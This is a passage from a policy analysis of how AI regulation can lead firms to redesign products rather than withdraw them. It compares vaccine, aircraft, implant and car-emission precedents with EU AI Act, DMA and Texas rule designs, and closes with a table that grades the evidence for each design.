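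The best explanation for why the implant suppliers left so readily is that the risk was large compared with their earnings. The carmakers, by contrast, could not leave without giving up their main business, so they had strong reasons both to find a fix and to lobby for more time.

The car case differs from the others in all these ways at once, so it can't show which difference mattered most. It also involved a regulator, while the others involved lawsuits. But regulation doesn't necessarily lead to redesign, or liability to withdrawal. Viscusi and Moore found that moderate liability encourages innovation, and a standard that nobody could meet would have left no cars on the market.

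### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies can leave a market and return far more easily than vaccine makers can. The National Research Council estimated that building and staffing a new vaccine plant would take two to four years, and warned that expert teams would break up once production stopped. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it within a month. AI withdrawals are therefore likely to be more common than those in older industries, but shorter and less damaging.

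The lesson from car emissions is also weaker for AI features because firms can easily block them by region. General Motors could not abandon the United States over a pollution limit, but Apple can withhold an assistant from European iPhones and keep selling the phones. A strict deadline is more likely to produce a redesign if it applies in a market too important for the firm to leave, or to a product it cannot easily separate from the rest of its business.

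A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a filter for every user at once, which is easier than repairing old planes. Holding the company responsible for a product it launched years ago is therefore more reasonable than holding Cessna responsible for a 47-year-old aircraft. Open-weight models are more like the aircraft, because the developer cannot update or recall copies that other people have downloaded. A time limit on liability might make sense for those models, but an 18-year limit would be far too long to help, since most models become outdated within a year or two.

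Regulators could test a car's exhaust and compare the result with a numerical limit. They can check some AI requirements almost as easily, such as whether a chatbot displays a warning. There is no similar measure of whether the chatbot gives safe advice to a suicidal teenager, so a developer may not know how much work is enough. A demanding target with a fixed date would work better for requirements that regulators can easily check.

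The implant case applies best to companies that sell a general-purpose model to many small businesses. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where large suppliers might cut off risky customers, particularly start-ups that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. If a medical start-up pays $500 a year for access to a model, a single $5 million claim against the model maker would equal 10,000 years of that customer's fees. The model maker might then ban medical uses and keep serving everyone else.

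But a model maker has more control over safety than DuPont had. DuPont's plastic was sound, and the company had no special knowledge of jaw joints, while a model's training can determine whether a medical app gives dangerous advice. Exempting all model makers from liability would remove one of their reasons to prevent such advice. Even the 1998 law did not protect plastics suppliers who helped design the implant or sold defective material. The law's protection would better suit someone who publishes a general dataset or a small piece of software for free, has no say in how others use it, and earns nothing that could pay for a lawsuit.

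## Which rule designs favour a safer redesign

Congress changed the law on vaccines, small aircraft and implants only after firms had begun to withdraw. Lawmakers can still write AI rules that make it easier for firms to redesign a feature than to withdraw it. The design of a rule affects when a firm learns what it must do, how much it has to spend, and what happens if it makes a mistake.

### Correct, withdraw, disable or recall

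The simplest design would require a firm to try repairing a faulty product before withdrawing it. The AI Act doesn't require this. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". (Withdrawal stops new sales, while a recall also reaches customers who already have the system.) The article lists correction first but doesn't rank the options, so a firm can probably withdraw a system that it could have repaired cheaply.

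National authorities also let the firm choose how to respond at first. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, if an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it must require the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. The authority restricts or bans the system only if the firm does not do enough.

A firm that needs more than 15 working days to fix a system has to withdraw it in the meantime. That is enough time for some repairs. OpenAI got ChatGPT back into Italy 17 days after receiving a list of changes, but Apple took three months to adapt its translation feature to the DMA. Withdrawal makes sense for a medical system that gives dangerous advice, but less sense for hiring software with a slight bias, because employers may go back to a method that was no fairer.

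A neighbouring provision provides for correction more clearly. If a firm has wrongly classed its system as not high-risk, the authority must require the firm to bring the system into compliance, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so it is too early to know which option firms will choose.

The Act may discourage repairs to systems that were on sale before the high-risk duties began, because a significant change to their design triggers all those duties. Suppose a hiring tool launched in 2026 unfairly rejects older applicants. If the repair counts as a significant change, a small provider might have to spend more than €100,000 on a quality management system, judging by the 2021 estimates. Leaving the fault alone would cost nothing under the high-risk rules, though discrimination law would still apply. Lawmakers could exempt changes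 that mainly fix a safety fault, but they would have to define the exemption narrowly, since a firm can describe almost any update as an improvement.

### Orders that name a fix

The AI Office's procedure favours redesign more. The office supervises most chatbots whose maker also trained the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. The EU's Digital Omnibus requires the office to explain which measures it is considering before it finds that a firm has broken the Act. Its final order must give the firm a "reasonable period" to comply, with no fixed maximum.

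The firm can also offer its own commitments to remedy the problem. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case. If the firm then breaks them, the office can reopen the case, and the firm risks the usual fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties until it complies.

The European Commission's *Article 93* describes a similar route for general-purpose models. The Commission can discuss a large-scale danger with the provider and make any safeguards the provider promises binding. The Commission can also ask the provider to withdraw the model, and the article does not require it to try safeguards first.

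The Italian cases are the best evidence for telling firms what they must fix, since ChatGPT returned within weeks of the regulator listing its conditions. But the fixes required of ChatGPT were easy, and regulators may ask for measures they can check, such as an age gate, rather than effective ones.

Negotiated remedies can also escape public scrutiny. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* criticises the Commission for negotiating DMA outcomes without proper checks and balances. The AI Office must publish the main content of its decisions on commitments, which partly answers that criticism. Publication also shows other firms what kind of fix the regulator will accept.

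### Cure periods

A cure period gives a firm time to fix a violation before anyone can penalise it. Texas's 2025 AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, includes one. The attorney general must tell a firm in writing which provisions it has broken, then wait 60 days before suing. If the firm fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue.

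A firm faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation it does not fix, and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million over a year, so ignoring the notice could be far more expensive than the original mistake. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that the right to cure has no end date.

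The Texas law will probably cause few withdrawals anyway, because most of its bans cover deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage suicide. California's privacy law provides better evidence, since it covered ordinary business practices and gave firms 30 days to fix violations. After the first year of enforcement, the state's attorney general reported that 75% of the firms that received notices had changed their practices in time, according to Duball's *California attorney general offers CCPA enforcement update, launches reporting tool*. The other 25% were either under investigation or still within the 30 days, according to MediaPost's *Most Companies Cure California Privacy Violations After Notices, AG Says*.

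Most of these violations were probably easy to fix. ZwillGen's *First Year of CCPA Enforcement is Dominated by the “Cure” Period* (2021) lists inadequate privacy notices, missing contract terms and problems with requests not to sell personal data. The 75% figure also doesn't show how many firms complied by dropping a feature. California let the right to cure expire at the start of 2023, as IAPP notes.

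The weakness of cure periods is that a firm can wait until the regulator catches it before making a fix. Suppose a redesign costs €8 million and the firm has a 10% chance of receiving a notice. A firm that complies at once pays €8 million, while one that waits pays €800,000 on average and keeps the unsafe version on sale in the meantime. Cure periods therefore suit mistakes that do little damage before someone notices them, such as a missing label.

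Texas gives firms some reason to look for faults, because a firm is not liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing. But that provision does not expressly require the firm to fix what it finds.

### Advance guidance

Cure periods come too late for a firm that won't launch until it knows what the rule requires. National authorities may advise firms on the AI Act, but the Act does not make that advice binding. Under the DMA, the Commission can adopt binding measures through a specification decision, as it did for Google's Android. It has three months from opening proceedings to issue preliminary findings and six months from the same date to adopt the measures.

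A ruling within six months is quick enough to change some decisions. In the earlier worked example, a feature earning €2.5 million a year needed an €8 million redesign that had a 60% chance of acceptance. The firm withdrew the feature because a ruling took a year, which left only €7.5 million of revenue to recover the cost. If the ruling took six months, €8.75 million would remain. The firm would make €750,000 if the ruling was favourable, so it would delay the feature instead of withdrawing it.

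The European Commission explains that these decisions carry no fines. It can still investigate the gatekeeper separately, and it can reopen the specification if the measures do not work.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides some evidence that clearer rules reduce delays. Late releases became rarer, though the companies' own growth could also explain this. The EU had more late releases than the UK, which could also be due to stricter enforcement.

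### Whether Apple's phased plan could have been lawful

Apple wanted 18 months after launching Siri AI in the EU to open the iPhone to rivals. The DMA gives the Commission little room to grant such a delay. The Commission can suspend a duty only if exceptional circumstances beyond the gatekeeper's control mean that compliance would threaten the economic viability of its EU business, and the lack of one assistant hardly threatens the viability of Apple's. The only other exemption is for public health or public security. Apple could argue that weak phone security endangers the public, but it would have to show more than a risk to individual users' data.

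The Commission set its own timetable in its July 2026 decision on Android, which gave Google until August 2027 to carry out most of the measures. Google has until August 2028 to let rivals use the feature that listens for a spoken wake-up phrase, according to Wolters Kluwer. That deadline is about 25 months after the decision, which is longer than Apple asked for. The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027.

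Phased access can therefore be lawful if the Commission sets the phases. Apple's case would still have been harder than Google's, because Apple's plan would have created a new advantage. Google's assistant was already on sale, so a later deadline prolonged an advantage it already had. The Commission has also been stricter with Apple before. The Commission says its decision on watches and headphones requires Apple to share new functions of the listed features once Apple itself has them.

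A compromise might have required Apple to open some functions to rivals at launch and the riskier ones later, after security checks. If the Commission had opened proceedings when Apple announced the delay in June 2026, its decision would have been due in December.

### Standards that arrive before the duties

Guidance for one company is slow and expensive, but a technical standard can resolve the same question for a whole industry. The AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", detailed specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A firm that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. In the worked example, this would raise the chance of acceptance to close to 100%, so the firm would have much less reason to wait.

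The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties largely because the standards for high-risk systems were not ready in time. National authorities and inspectors were late too.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
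| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation for each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Cooley explains that without standards, firms would have had to prove compliance before they had final benchmarks. But the postponement also created uncertainty, because the Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it became law six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Until then, firms had to decide whether to spend money on meeting a deadline that might move.

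The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. That helps firms plan, but they could face the same problem again. For example, the Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after launch is not due until September 2027, three months before the first of these duties starts.

The Omnibus is good evidence that late standards make a law hard to apply. It doesn't show that earlier standards would have prevented withdrawals, because the duties had not begun. The postponement also reduces safety, because people whom AI systems assess for jobs or university places must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Wharton reports that some critics regard it as a surrender to lobbying by large technology companies. The EU could have answered both concerns better by starting the duties that need no technical standard on time, much as American carmakers had to meet temporary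 emission limits while they developed the technology for stricter ones.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, shortly before the duties for those models began on 2 August. Signing the code gives a firm a clearer way to show that it complies, but not the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. There is no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any launch over the next ten months, but this is weak evidence that the code worked, because some companies launched without fully complying.

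### Results or methods

A performance standard sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. This favours redesign because the firm can look for the cheapest fix, as Honda did when it met American emission limits with a new engine instead of a catalytic converter.

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes works this way for general image generators. The amendment suggests safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering users' requests, but does not require any particular one. The safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" the chance of making them. Even an app built to make nude images could in principle stay on sale if it could reliably prove that the person shown had consented, though few apps for undressing strangers could do so.

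It is hard to know when a result is good enough. Honda could measure its exhaust in grams per mile, but "sufficiently reduce" has no numerical threshold, so a developer can't be certain that a filter blocking 99% of attempts complies.

Results can also be harder for outsiders to check than methods. The Commission's draft measures for Android would have required Google to provide a programming interface for several features, which rivals could have tested themselves. For some of those features, the final decision requires only that rivals get the same ability. Wolters Kluwer argues that this will make Google's compliance harder to supervise.

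Lawmakers can require a result and also publish one method that they will accept. A cautious firm can follow that method, and a firm with a better idea can try to prove that it achieves the result. Harmonised standards are meant to provide such a method, which is another reason their absence mattered.

### Lighter duties for small firms and low-risk products

Fixed costs fall most heavily on small products, so simpler paperwork can keep some of them on the market. The amended AI Act lets small and medium-sized firms, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", use a shorter documentation form that inspectors must accept. It also extends simplified quality management, previously available only to the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies.

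The small provider in the earlier cost estimate needed its product to earn €137,000 to €162,000 a year. If the simplified rules halved what it spends on setting up, certifying and maintaining its quality system, the required earnings would fall to between €83,000 and €96,000 a year. The actual saving will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

The evidence for this design comes mostly from the GDPR, after which little-used apps and local news sites were the most likely to leave. This supports the view that rules drive out small providers, but it doesn't test whether this design would keep them in the market. A small firm can also do serious harm, for example by selling a faulty diagnostic tool to hundreds of hospitals. It is therefore safer to simplify the paperwork than the safety requirements, and the Act requires small firms to keep the same level of protection.

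Scaling duties to risk avoids this problem, because the maker of a harmless product has little to redesign. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or to improve a machine's performance, unless its failure would endanger people. A washing machine maker should therefore have no reason to remove an AI feature that only chooses a better cycle.

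But firms can use these categories to avoid responsibility. If someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company must normally help the new provider with documents and testing. It doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that customers may not use its system in this way. A supplier can therefore withdraw from medical or hiring uses by adding a sentence to its terms, much as plastics suppliers refused to sell to implant makers. The small firms that build medical and hiring products would then lose information they need to make them safe.

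### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests a product under a plan agreed with the regulator. The firm can find out whether a redesign is acceptable before paying for a full launch, and the regulator can learn how the product works before deciding what to require.

Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries, by August 2027. The AI Office may set up another for systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms. If a project uses personal data, the data protection authorities must take part. Their involvement could be valuable because data protection law caused most of the known delays to AI models, and approval from an AI regulator alone would not settle data protection questions. Texas has created a sandbox that offers legal protection and limited market access to firms testing a system without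 the usual licence.

Sandboxes suit new products better than existing ones, because the EU version is for testing before launch. Each firm admitted also takes up officials' time, so most firms will still have to rely on general guidance. The effect of sandboxes on withdrawals under the AI Act is untested, because the high-risk duties have not started. The first of those duties will start only four months after the deadline for opening sandboxes, which is too soon for many projects to finish.

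### Compensation funds and subsidies

If a redesign is worth more to the public than to the firm, a subsidy can make up the difference. Suppose the small provider's medical tool earns €120,000 a year but needs €137,000 to cover its compliance costs. A grant of €17,000 a year would keep it on sale in a compliant form. Tsoy's model supports this reasoning, but only in theory.

The AI Act mostly makes firms pay instead. A provider that needs an outside assessment pays for it, and the AI Office can recover its enforcement costs from firms that break the rules. Subsidies for individual firms also give any firm that expects one a reason to exaggerate its costs. Governments could reduce that problem by paying for things every firm can use, such as test data or free training.

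A compensation fund deals with unpredictable lawsuits, as the American vaccine programme did. That programme would be difficult to copy for AI, because it has a list of recognisable injuries, and bad advice from a chatbot leaves no such pattern. A fund could also weaken firms' reasons to prevent harm, unless firms with worse safety records paid more into it.

### Stalling, threats to leave and justified bans

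Each of these designs gives firms time, information, money or a second chance. A firm can use extra time to build a safer product or to keep earning from the old one, and regulators often can't tell which until the time has run out. An extension is harder to abuse if the firm has to meet interim targets and loses the extra time when it misses one.

Exemptions can also reward threats to leave. If one company gets an exemption by withholding a popular feature, its competitors will try the same. This is a good reason for the Commission to refuse Apple an exemption. The Commission's spokesman argued that rival assistants would not have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during an exemption, the Associated Press reported. He also said it was not for gatekeepers to decide "who gets to innovate in Europe", according to Euronews (2026).

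The Commission can refuse an exemption and still give guidance. The Android timetable was also generous, but the Commission set it after a public consultation and the duty itself did not change. Clear instructions can also make bargaining easier to spot, because a firm that has them can no longer blame uncertainty for staying away. If the regulator then stands firm, the firm loses money by waiting, as in the earlier example, where each year of holding out cost it €4 million. But if the regulator has misjudged the firm and the cost of compliance really is too high, standing firm just keeps the product out.

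Withdrawal is the right result for some functions. The EU postponed its high-risk duties in July 2026 but gave makers of nudification apps only four months' notice of the new ban, with no exception for apps already on sale. A longer notice period would have helped the makers find customers rather than develop safeguards. A ban is easier to justify when it covers only the dangerous function, as California's order on Waymo's freeway driving did, because the firm can keep offering the rest of its product.

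### Matching the design to the cause

The table grades the evidence that each rule design leads firms to redesign or return. "Moderate" means that firms adapted or came back after the law changed, but other causes may have contributed. "Weak" means that the evidence is indirect or has other plausible explanations.

| Cause of withdrawal | Design that addresses it | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
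| Cost: compliance costs more than a small product earns | Simpler paperwork for small firms; subsidies | Weak: small products tend to leave first, but the remedies are untested for AI | Firms may exaggerate their costs |
| Cost: unpredictable lawsuits | Compensation fund or a time limit on claims | Moderate: aircraft makers returned and implant patents recovered after US reforms | Firms have less reason to prevent harm |
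| Uncertainty before launch | Binding guidance; standards published before duties begin | Weak: late AI models became rarer as the law became clearer, but companies also matured | Firms may wait for guidance that comes late |
| Uncertainty after an order | A list of fixes and conditions for return | Weak: ChatGPT returned within weeks, but its fixes were easy | Regulators may choose fixes that are easy to check |
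| Uncertainty about minor faults | Cure period | Weak: 75% of notified firms in California changed their practices, but withdrawals were not counted | Firms can wait until someone catches them |
| No available fix yet | Later deadline with interim targets; sandbox | Moderate for deadlines, from car emissions; untested for sandboxes under the AI Act | Firms can use the time to stall |
| No available fix because the function is the harm | Narrow ban | Too early to judge for nudification apps; withdrawal is the aim | Users may find a worse substitute |
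| Bargaining | Clear instructions, a public timetable and no private exemptions | Weak: Yahoo complied when it faced fines, but Facebook won changes after blocking news | The product stays away if the firm's costs are real |
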